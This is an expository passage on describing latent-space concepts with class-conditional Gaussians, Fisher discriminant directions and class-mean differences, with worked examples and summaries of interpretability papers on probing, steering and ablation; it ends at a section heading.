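# Class-conditional Gaussians and differences of class means as concept axes in a model's latent space

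## Latent vectors, class means and what a direction can be used for

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes an input, an image or a piece of text in numerical form, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. The numbers a chosen layer outputs for one input form that input's latent vector (also called its activations or hidden state), and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Training adjusts these numbers until the final output is correct, but nobody assigns meanings to them individually, so a latent vector is at first an unreadable list.

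One family of methods for interpreting a latent space uses the average position of each class's members, their scatter around that average, and the line from one class's average to another's. If one class contains smiling faces and the other neutral ones, that line is a candidate for a "smiling" axis. A direction in latent space with a human-readable meaning is called a concept axis, or a concept activation vector (CAV) in work on image classifiers.

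### Layers, and what comes after them

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes $a^{(0)} = x$ for the input and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ for the output of layer $l$, so the network's final output is $a^{(L)}$. To study a single layer, the network can be split in two. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ stands for the layers up to the chosen one and $h$ for the rest. The latent vector is $z = g(x)$, and the remaining layers compute the output $h(z)$ from it.

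After the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the latent vector $z$ has 100,352 entries. In the more recent EVA-02-L/14, the last layer has 1,049,600. A language model computes a separate latent vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of a text, taken from a layer a little under halfway through the network. This vector has several thousand entries and is the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of every block up to that layer. Models' latent spaces differ in dimension and in what their axes represent, so a direction in one has no meaning in another until someone fits a map between the two.

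A variational autoencoder (VAE) differs from these networks in what follows the latent vector. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) describes two parts. The encoder takes a data point and produces a probability distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder takes a latent vector and produces a distribution over data points. In an image VAE one can therefore pick any point of the latent space, including points where no real input ever landed, and look at the picture that comes out. Training balances two demands, which Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, writes as

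$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\beta\sigma_x^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - f(z)\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the decoder, and the first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution $q$ differs from a standard Gaussian. The balance between the two terms depends on $\beta$ and the noise level $\sigma_x^2$.

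A decoder lets a researcher see what changes along an axis between two classes. Kalinin encodes handwritten zeros and ones in two dimensions, fits a Gaussian to each digit's encoded points, and decodes points along the line between the two class means to see how one digit turns into the other. A classifier or a language model turns $h$ into class scores or next-token probabilities, so a researcher who moves a point in its latent space sees only how those numbers change. Its usual training objective also has no term that pulls latent vectors toward a Gaussian, so any Gaussian is a description added afterwards. Even for the VAE, Kalinin warns that the latent coordinates are not automatically physical variables, and that an encoded cloud with zero mean and unit variance can still consist of separate clumps.

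### Mean, covariance and the Gaussian

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, recommend thinking of a dataset as a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. In a latent space each input contributes one point, and the inputs of one class form a cloud of their own. The mean of class $k$ is the centre of its cloud:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} z_i,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the class. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from the mean along that coordinate, and its square root is the standard deviation. Covariance concerns two coordinates at once. It is the average product of their deviations from the mean, so it is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together, and zero when neither goes along with the other in a linear way. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation,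 which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix collects all of this,

$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} (z_i - \mu_k)(z_i - \mu_k)^\top,$$

with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. For a latent vector of 4,000 entries that comes to about eight million distinct numbers.

For any unit vector $u$ (a vector of length one), the projection $u^\top z$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, giving the position of $z$ along $u$. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019) show in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* that the variance of these positions is $u^\top \Sigma u$. So $\Sigma$ determines the spread of the cloud along every direction, including those that mix many coordinates.

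A multivariate Gaussian, or multivariate normal distribution, is the bell curve in many dimensions. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, give its density as

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma|}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $|\Sigma|$ the determinant of the covariance matrix. The product inside the exponential is a squared distance from the mean, but one that counts each step in units of the local spread. A step along a narrow direction of the cloud lowers the density a lot, and a step of the same length along a wide direction hardly at all. Points of equal density therefore lie on ellipsoids, stretched where the cloud is wide. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the ellipsoids become spheres and the distance is the ordinary one. A class-conditional Gaussian is this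 formula with the mean and covariance of one class put in. The formula needs the inverse of $\Sigma$, which does not exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as there often are in practice.

"Variance" can mean two things once there is more than one class. Suppose a school has two equally large year groups with average heights of 110 and 150 cm, and a variance of 25 within each. A pupil drawn from the whole school has a height with variance 425, because the 40 cm gap between the groups adds 400 to the 25. The within-class covariance leaves the gap out. It averages the covariance matrices of the classes, weighted by class size:

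$$\Sigma_W = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Sigma_k .$$

The total covariance $\Sigma_T$ ignores the labels and measures spread around the overall mean $\mu$. The two differ by the spread of the class means themselves,

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B, \qquad \Sigma_B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top ,$$

provided that all three use the same scaling (some authors use sums where others use averages). A dimension can thus vary little within each class and a great deal over the whole dataset.

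### The method in brief, and a small example

The method first fits a Gaussian to the latent vectors of each class. It then keeps the dimensions with the lowest within-class variance, on the assumption that a class is defined by what its members share. This is the low-variance rule. Finally, it subtracts the mean of class A from the mean of class B and takes the difference, $\Delta\mu = \mu_B - \mu_A$, as the axis of whatever concept distinguishes B from A.

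The classes need not match the labels the network was trained on. In the FastCAV experiments, a concept is a set of 60 images that share some visual property, and the other class is 60 random images. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the general case, in which a linear classifier separates two classes that each have their own mean and covariance.

An invented latent space with three coordinates is enough to try all of this by hand. Class A has mean $(0, 0, 0)$ and class B has mean $(2, 0, 0)$. Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix,

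$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The third is independent of them and has variance 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). Each class forms a tilted ellipse in the plane of the first two coordinates and is nearly flat along the third.

### Reading, steering and ablation

A direction can be used in three ways. One is reading, also called probing, which projects a latent vector $z$ onto a direction $w$ and uses the score $w^\top z$ to estimate whether the concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker read sentiment from Yelp reviews this way, where a good direction gives positive reviews higher scores than negative ones.

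Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the latent vector and then running the rest of the network. Sadeghi and Becker use $z' = z + a\|z\|w$, where $w$ has length one, so the strength $a$ sets the size of the push relative to the length of $z$. When they steered three language models toward "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts.

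Ablation removes the component of the latent vector $z$ along a unit direction $u$ and leaves everything orthogonal to $u$ unchanged: $z' = z - (u^\top z)\,u$. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating sentiment directions at every token and every layer reduced Pythia-2.8b's accuracy at labelling reviews to 62%. These directions were found by a training procedure rather than by subtracting class means.

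Reading a direction leaves the network's computation unchanged. The other two operations change $z$ and then run $h$ on the result, so they can help show whether the network uses the direction. Reading can't show this, because a direction can correlate with a label even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a latent vector has two coordinates, the remaining layers compute $h(z) = 5z_1$, and $z_2$ happens to rise and fall with $z_1$ in the data. Then $z_2$ predicts the output well, but adding ten to it or setting it to zero doesn't change the output, because $h$ ignores it. Only $z_1$ carries a causal feature, meaning a property such that changing it alone changes the output. In a real network, $h$ consists of many nonlinear layers, so nobody can identify the causal features just by looking at a formula.

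The labels can also coincide with an attribute other than the one of interest. If the positive reviews in a dataset are mostly about restaurants and the negative ones mostly about plumbers, then topic is a confounder, an attribute that differs between the two sets along with sentiment. A direction that separates the sets may reflect either topic or sentiment.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about latent vectors by the evidence they need, using refusal (a language model declining a request) as their running example. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's latent vectors, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Changing the vectors and seeing a change in how often the model refuses shows that the intervention has an effect under the conditions of the test. Claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism requires further evidence. *Do Language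 Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Steering along emotion directions shifted the models' sentiment predictions in the expected way, which the paper takes as proof that the models are sensitive to those directions, not that they normally rely on them.

It also matters whether an ablation is tested on the model's own output or on a separate classifier. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that ablating a pleasantness axis in three language models made sentiment harder to classify, but it measured this with a separate classifier fitted to the unaltered latent vectors. The result shows what such a classifier can still extract from the ablated vectors, and is only indirect evidence about the model's own output.

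### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how to represent a concept using class means and covariances. Some describe the class by a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, as *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) does for the classes of an image classifier. Others separate the classes with the discriminant direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which corrects the mean difference for within-class covariance. The AI research group EleutherAI makes a mathematical case for the plain mean difference in its post *diff in means*, and Schmalwasser and colleagues use that difference to represent concepts in image classifiers. Joshi and colleagues argue that a causal claim about any direction needs support from an intervention.

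One person can hold several of these views at once, since they address different needs. An engineer might keep a Gaussian for each class to catch unusual inputs, run a detector on the corrected direction, and steer with the plain mean difference. The same engineer might still decline to say that the model relies on any of these until an experiment on the model's output shows that it does.

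## The case for describing each class by a Gaussian

Researchers fit a Gaussian to each class to describe what its members have in common, whereas the line between two class means shows only how the classes differ. They treat the mean as the typical member. The covariance matrix describes how far, and in which directions, a vector can differ from that mean and still plausibly belong to the class. Kalinin uses a prototype model of this kind, which separates the identity of a class from the continuous variation within it.

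Peter Gärdenfors proposed an older version of this idea in cognitive science. He described a concept as a convex region of a geometric space, so that anything lying between two instances of the concept is also an instance. He pointed to evidence on how people divide up colours, and to the relative ease of learning convex regions. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, make membership a matter of degree. They define a concept as a function $C(z)$ that runs from 0 (not an instance) to 1 (fully an instance), and a prototypical instance as any point where $C$ reaches its maximum. In place of convexity, they require the logarithm of $C$ to be concave. A point halfway between two fairly good examples of red is then at least as good an example as the worse of the two. A Gaussian without its normalising constant satisfies this condition, equalling 1 at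 the mean and falling off at a rate that depends on $\Sigma$. Many other functions also satisfy it, and Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, say they picked Gaussians because VAEs typically use them and the mathematics is convenient.

### Fitting the Gaussians and scoring a new point

Fitting the Gaussians requires no gradient training. A researcher picks a layer, runs labelled examples through the network up to that layer, and computes the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each class's latent vectors. For a Gaussian, these averages are the maximum-likelihood estimates, so no other mean and covariance would make the observed vectors more probable. The fit also includes each class's share of the examples, $\pi_k = n_k/n$.

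In practice, the choice of covariance matrix often depends on the number of examples. A full matrix for each class lets every cloud have its own width and tilt, but it has by far the most parameters to estimate and so needs the most examples. A diagonal matrix keeps only the variances and treats the coordinates as independent within the class, so a cloud can be stretched or compressed along the axes but not tilted. A shared matrix, usually the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, gives all classes the same shape and is estimated from their pooled examples.

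To score a new point $z$ against class $k$, one computes the squared distance from the Gaussian's exponent, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_k^2(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

In one dimension, $D_k$ is simply the number of standard deviations between $z$ and the mean. In the three-coordinate example, a step of 0.5 from A's mean along the first coordinate gives a distance of 0.83, and the same step along the third coordinate gives 5. The first step is unremarkable for a member of A. The second practically rules membership out. The log-likelihood adds a correction for the size of the cloud:

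$$\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D_k^2(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

A Gaussian that covers more space has to be thinner at its centre, and the middle term accounts for this.

In high dimensions, typical members of a Gaussian class lie far from its mean, even though the density is highest there. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, $D_k^2$, averages $d$, the number of dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, nearly all members therefore lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 63, because each differs from the mean in thousands of small ways. Someone who wants to flag unusual inputs should compare $D_k^2$ with $d$ rather than with zero.

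### From scores to a decision

Bayes' theorem turns the scores into class probabilities:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(z \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(z \mid j)} .$$

The decision rule picks the class with the highest value. With two classes it is enough to look at the log-odds of B against A. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the terms that are quadratic in $z$ cancel, and what remains is linear:

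$$f(z) = w^\top z + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_B - \mu_A),$$

$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_B^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_A^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_A + \log\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}.$$

This is linear discriminant analysis. The boundary $f(z) = 0$ is flat, and $w$ is the discriminant direction. If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms remain and the boundary is generally curved. This is quadratic discriminant analysis, which can distinguish two classes with the same mean if one is more spread out than the other.

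The point $(1, 1, 0)$ in the example is equally far from both class means in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 to A and 10 to B. If the classes are equally common, the rule gives A a probability of 98.8%. The Mahalanobis distances differ because the first two coordinates rise and fall together within each class, and the point's offset from A's mean fits that pattern while its offset from B's mean does not.

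The rule assigns the point $(0, 0, 1)$ to A with 99.6% confidence, although the point lies ten standard deviations from A's mean and slightly further from B's. This happens because Bayes' theorem only compares the two classes with each other. The point's log-likelihood is very low under both, so the Gaussians show that it belongs to neither class. A classifier trained only to separate A from B gives no such warning, which is probably the best practical reason to model the classes rather than just the boundary between them.

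### The low-variance rule

The covariance matrix also suggests a way to find out what defines a class. In a class of red squares of any size in any position, colour and shape hardly differ between members, while size and position differ a lot. The reasoning is that belonging to the class fixes the value of any latent dimension that stays constant across its members, so dimensions that vary freely can't be part of the definition.

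The low-variance rule turns this reasoning into a procedure. It is assembled from ideas in related work on concept models, rather than taken from one founding paper. By coordinate, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the variance of each coordinate over the members of class $k$, which is the diagonal of $\Sigma_k$.
2. Sort the coordinates from the smallest variance to the largest.
3. Keep the first $m$ of them, or all those below a chosen threshold.
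4. Describe the class by its mean on the coordinates kept, and ignore the rest.

This version works only if the network stores properties along single coordinates. The second version drops that requirement. It decomposes the covariance matrix into eigenvectors, $\Sigma_k = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top$, where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the class along $u_i$, and keeps the directions with the smallest $\lambda_i$. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, keeps those with the largest.

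In the example, the coordinate version selects the third coordinate first (variance 0.01), and the other two tie with variance 1. The eigenvector version also selects the third coordinate first, though the two classes have the same mean there. It then selects the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has variance 0.2. The class means lie 3.2 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 2 along the first coordinate. The eigenvector version therefore finds a low-variance, informative combination of two coordinates that each have higher variance on their own.

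The rule also depends on units, because a coordinate with small numbers has a small variance whatever it encodes. A more defensible version first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. With equally common classes, the within-class share of the total variance is then 0.5 for the first coordinate and 1 for each of the others, so the first coordinate ranks first. This version selects dimensions that vary little within the class relative to the whole dataset, so it depends on the other classes as well.

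### Which dimensions belong to a concept

Shaikh and colleagues built an early model, the Conceptual VAE, that comes close to giving each class its own Gaussian. They trained it on 3,000 computer-generated images of coloured shapes, each with four labels, for example blue, small, square and bottom. Four of the latent space's six dimensions are for colour, size, shape and position, and the other two are for whatever the labels leave out. An ordinary VAE pulls every encoded image toward the same standard Gaussian. The Conceptual VAE instead pulls the colour dimension of a blue image toward a Gaussian for "blue" and the size dimension of a small image toward a Gaussian for "small", and it adjusts those Gaussians during training. Each label ends up with a mean and a variance on the dimension it describes.

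The model classifies an image by encoding it as a Gaussian and choosing, on each dimension, the concept with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that Gaussian. On 300 test images, the accuracy was 1.00 for colour and shape, 0.99 for size and 0.97 for position. The task is trivial for a modern image classifier, and Shaikh and colleagues used it only to check that the learned concepts are usable. A more striking result is that, with seven colours, the model arranged them in rainbow order along the colour dimension, although the labels gave no order.

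The learned values also allow a small check of the low-variance rule. The Gaussian for "red" has a variance of about 0.03 on the colour dimension. Red images come in every shape, size and position, and combining the means and variances learned for the words for these properties gives the red class a variance of about 0.22 on shape, 0.42 on size and 0.69 on position. The rule would therefore correctly pick colour, out of these four dimensions, as the one that defines red.

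The check favours the rule, because the labels had already reserved a dimension for colour. Shaikh and colleagues doubt that this much supervision will scale to realistic images. One of the spare dimensions also picked up some information about size. Because each concept is a product of separate one-dimensional Gaussians, the model can't represent correlations between a concept's properties. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a banana, whose sweetness is correlated with its colour. A full covariance matrix could represent that correlation.

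Most datasets have labels for classes but not for dimensions. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, worked out when class labels alone are enough. They split the latent vector into a core part, which depends on the class, and a style part, which doesn't. For an input of class $y$ they assume

$$z \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu_y\\ \mu\end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix}D_y & 0\\ 0 & G\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

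The mean $\mu_y$ and the diagonal covariance $D_y$ of the core part change from class to class, while $\mu$ and $G$ are the same for all classes. In a chest X-ray, the shape of the heart is core if the disease alters it, and the quirks of the scanner are style. A dimension counts as style if it has the same distribution in every class, regardless of how much it varies.

Their network, CLAP, has two encoders and one decoder. The first encoder takes only the image, and its core dimensions feed a simple classifier. The second takes the image and its labels. Both encoders must use the same latent space because they share a decoder, and a penalty removes unneeded dimensions. Taeb and colleagues prove that with unlimited, noise-free data, some regularity conditions, and classes whose core distributions differ enough, the core dimensions match the true concepts up to order and scale. Good prediction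 alone doesn't guarantee this, since a model whose dimensions are linear mixtures of the true concepts could classify just as well.

The synthetic tests of CLAP used three image collections, with binary labels derived from known properties such as object size and colour. Accuracy exceeded 0.99, and varying one core dimension at a time changed one property at a time in the decoded image. With only one label per image, recovery of these properties got worse, as the theory predicts. On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903, against 0.898 for an earlier VAE classifier called CCVAE. Heart shape and lung shape varied along separate dimensions in CLAP but changed together in CCVAE. However, the X-rays come with no known values for these properties, so the names "heart shape" and "lung shape" come from people looking at the decoded images.

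The Gaussian assumption may not be essential to this kind of result. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) studies how to identify concepts from classes without assuming a particular distribution for the latent variables. It uses a binary matrix to represent the connections between classes and concepts. It also argues that it is natural to assume concepts are independent within a class. For example, wings and feathers are related, but once we know that an animal is a bird, the presence of one adds no information about the other.

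### Letting the Gaussians do the classifying

A Gaussian fitted to a network after training may have no bearing on how the network makes decisions. One way around this is to use the Gaussians as the classifier, so that the description is also the decision rule. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues did this in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024). During training, GdVAE learns a mean and a diagonal covariance for each class, and its classifier applies Bayes' theorem to them with no further parameters. The encoder also takes the class as an input, which is unknown at test time. The model therefore starts with the class frequencies as its guess, encodes the image, classifies it, and repeats with the improved guess.

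The restriction lowers accuracy only slightly on easy data. GdVAE scored 99.0% on handwritten digits and 96.7% on the gender of celebrities in photographs, while the same architecture with an unrestricted classifier scored 99.3% and 96.7%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where GdVAE scored 65.1% and the unrestricted version scored 69.0%.

What the Gaussians buy is an explanation in closed form. A counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that would produce a requested output. For its explanations GdVAE assumes a covariance shared by the classes, so the log-odds are linear, and the answer is a straight step from $z$ along some direction $v$:

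$$z' = z + \kappa v, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta - w^\top z - b}{w^\top v},$$

where $\delta$ is the requested log-odds. If "smallest" refers to ordinary distance, $v$ is the discriminant direction $w$. If it refers to Mahalanobis distance, $v$ is $\Sigma w$, and since $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_B - \mu_A)$, this is just the mean difference. Both directions are optimal, each for its own notion of distance. In the three-coordinate example, the step from A's mean to the boundary has length 0.78 along $w$ and 1 along the mean difference. In Mahalanobis distance the order flips, to 1.74 and 1.67.

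Haselhoff and colleagues requested confidences from 5% to 95%, decoded the resulting vectors into images, and classified those images again. The correlation between requested and obtained confidence was 0.95 for zeros and ones, and 0.81 to 0.82 for smiling faces, with almost no difference between the two directions. EBPE, a rival method with its own trained encoder and decoder, reached 0.94 on the faces, but its images looked much less natural. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, was 192, compared with 86 for Haselhoff and colleagues' method.

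Haselhoff and colleagues also moved inputs straight toward the mean of the opposite class. The decoded mean for "smiling" was a woman's face, so a class mean also includes other features common among the class's examples. They connect this to the smile classifier's accuracy, which was 91.1% for women and 89.9% for men. But the accuracy for men varied between training runs by at least as much as this gap, so the decoded face is better evidence of an imbalance than the accuracies are.

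Classification by Gaussians also works on top of a network that someone else has trained. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-QDA*, start from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They choose a list of concept words, such as "pointy-eared", and compute one score per word. The resulting vector has a name for every coordinate from the outset. They then fit a mean and a full covariance matrix to the score vectors of each class and classify with the quadratic rule. Its accuracy depended heavily on the number of concepts:

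| Dataset | Concepts | CLIP-QDA | Linear classifier on CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 20 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MIT scenes (interiors) | 25 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| PASCAL-Part (objects) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the drop to the Gaussian assumption, which fitted worse in their checks as they added concepts. The drop may be due as much to the number of parameters to be estimated. A full covariance matrix over 5,000 scores has about 12.5 million distinct entries per class, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

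The fitted Gaussians give two kinds of explanation. For a pair of classes, each concept gets the value $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in class $i$. A sign added to this value shows which class scores higher. For a single image, a closed-form solution gives the smallest change to one concept score that would change the predicted class, measured in standard deviations of that class.

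To test these, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a classifier on only black cats and white cars. The concepts "Black" and "White" became far more important than in a classifier trained on cats and cars of both colours. The biased classifier labelled a white cat "car", and slightly reducing the "White" score changed the label to "cat". This is a real intervention on the decision rule, because the rule consists only of these Gaussians. But it changes the score rather than the picture, so it doesn't show how faithfully CLIP's "White" score tracks the colour.

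They also measured how often the explanations found the relevant concepts. In the biased tasks with cats, dogs and cars, the single-image method recovered 27% of the colour concepts, compared with 12% for random guessing. An adaptation of LIME, a standard explanation method, recovered 40% but took about 25 times as long. On PASCAL-Part, the single-image method recovered 16%, barely above the 13% for random guessing.

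### More than one Gaussian

Some classes clearly don't form a single cluster. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest giving a class several Gaussians. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a VAE with a mixture of 50 or 100 Gaussians that covers the whole dataset, without assigning any of them to a particular class. The encoder estimates the probability that an image came from each Gaussian, and a linear layer uses those probabilities to predict the class. Several classes that look alike can share one Gaussian.

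The difference shows when items in the same class look unlike each other. Blanchard and colleagues trained a version of ProtoGMVAE to tell odd digits from even ones, and the centres of its Gaussians decoded into recognisable digits, including all ten. ProtoVAE, an earlier model that assigns its prototypes to classes, produced mostly abstract shapes on the same task. On the four standard datasets ProtoGMVAE was slightly less accurate than ProtoVAE, scoring 99.1% against 99.4% on handwritten digits and 82.0% against 84.6% on CIFAR-10. Because a class described this way has several centres, there is no obvious pair of means to draw a concept axis between.

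## The case for correcting the direction by the spread within classes

The discriminant direction $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ corrects the obvious concept axis, the difference of class means $\Delta\mu$, for the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$. Members of both classes may vary a great deal along $\Delta\mu$, so the classes are often easier to tell apart along another axis. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, no other direction separates them as well as $w$, which is a strong reason to use it for reading a concept.

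### Fisher's criterion

The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher (1936), who in *The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems* looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best told species of iris apart. In a latent space, a good direction $w$ puts the average scores $w^\top z$ of the two classes far apart and keeps the scores within each class close together. Fisher's criterion is the ratio of the between-class variance of the score to its within-class variance:

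$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_B\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w} = \pi_A \pi_B\,\frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}.$$

The second form holds because, with two classes, $\Sigma_B$ equals $\pi_A\pi_B\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. The class shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are constants, so they do not affect which $w$ is best. The length of $w$ does not matter either, because it cancels.

A change of variables gives the maximum. Let $\Sigma_W^{1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma_W$, and set $v = \Sigma_W^{1/2}w$ and $m = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$. The ratio, leaving out the constants, becomes $(v^\top m)^2/\|v\|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\|m\|^2$, and it reaches that value when $v$ is parallel to $m$. Converting back,

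$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}v \;\propto\; \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

The maximum, $\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two class means. The discriminant direction attains this maximum whenever $\Sigma_W$ is invertible, even if the classes are not Gaussian.

### Subtracting shared noise

In the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate drops out at once. The class means are equal there, and it is independent of the other two, so its weight is zero. The low-variance rule ranked this coordinate first. On the remaining two coordinates the mean difference is $(2, 0)$, and

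$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}5\\-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class averages lie 2 apart along the mean difference, and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so the separation is 2 standard deviations. The averages lie 10 apart along $(5, -4)$. The variance within each class in that direction is $25 + 16 - 2\cdot 20\cdot 0.8 = 9$, so the standard deviation is 3 and the separation rises to 3.33 standard deviations.

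The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of such a score, is the probability that a random member of B scores higher than a random member of A. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, AUROC depends only on the separation, and here it rises from about 0.92 to 0.99. With a cut-off halfway between the class averages, the share of misclassified examples falls from 16% to 5%.

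The second coordinate gets a weight of $-4$, even though the two classes have the same mean there, because it carries information about the noise in the first coordinate. It carries no information about the class on its own, but subtracting it helps remove that noise. Similarly, if one microphone records a speaker over the hum of the ventilation and another records only the hum, subtracting the second recording from the first makes the speech clearer.

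Likewise, in the example, the best linear prediction of the first coordinate's deviation from its class mean is 0.8 times the second coordinate's deviation. Subtracting this prediction gives the score $z_1 - 0.8z_2$, whose coefficients are the direction $(5, -4)$ divided by five. The gap between the class averages is still 2, but the within-class variance drops from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The point $(1, 1, 0)$, which the Gaussian rule assigned to A, has a corrected score of 0.2, compared with averages of 0 for A and 2 for B.

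The weights thus define how to compute a score, but they are a poor guide to which coordinates change with the concept. The case for the plain mean difference relies on this point.

### Why no other score does better

Fisher's criterion compares only linear scores, by their means and variances. If the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance, no score of any kind has a higher AUROC than the discriminant score, as Sadeghi and Becker note. This is because the log-odds of B against A equal the discriminant score plus a constant, so ranking examples by this score is the same as ranking them by their probability of belonging to B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a cut-off on that ranking detects as many members of B as any test can for a given rate of false alarms. In the example, even a large neural network given the same coordinates could not exceed an AUROC of 0.99.

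Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, reach the same direction by examining how class probability responds to small steps. In the shared-covariance case, a step changes the class probability only through its component along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. In the example, a step of $(4, 5)$ moves 4 units along the mean difference, twice the distance between the class means, but leaves the probability of B unchanged. The step raises both coordinates in the same proportion as the noise does, so it is not evidence of a change of class.

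They add that this direction runs along the line joining the class centres, but that is true only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, for example when the classes are spherical. In the example, the two directions are 39 degrees apart.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also argue that training makes a classifier sensitive to these same steps. Minimising the usual classification loss should make a network's activity change fastest where an input crosses from one class to another. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on three Gaussian classes in the plane. After training, its activity was most sensitive to steps near the class boundaries and perpendicular to them. The experiment gives a reason to expect discriminant directions to matter in a trained classifier, but its steps are changes to the input, so it doesn't test a direction computed from a hidden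 layer's latent vectors.

If the covariances differ between classes, the best direction changes from point to point. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give this direction as the gradient of the log-odds, which contains a term proportional to the difference of the two inverse covariance matrices. A single axis based on the averaged $\Sigma_W$ is still the best one by Fisher's criterion, but it no longer gives the best possible classifier.

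### From the corrected direction to the plain one

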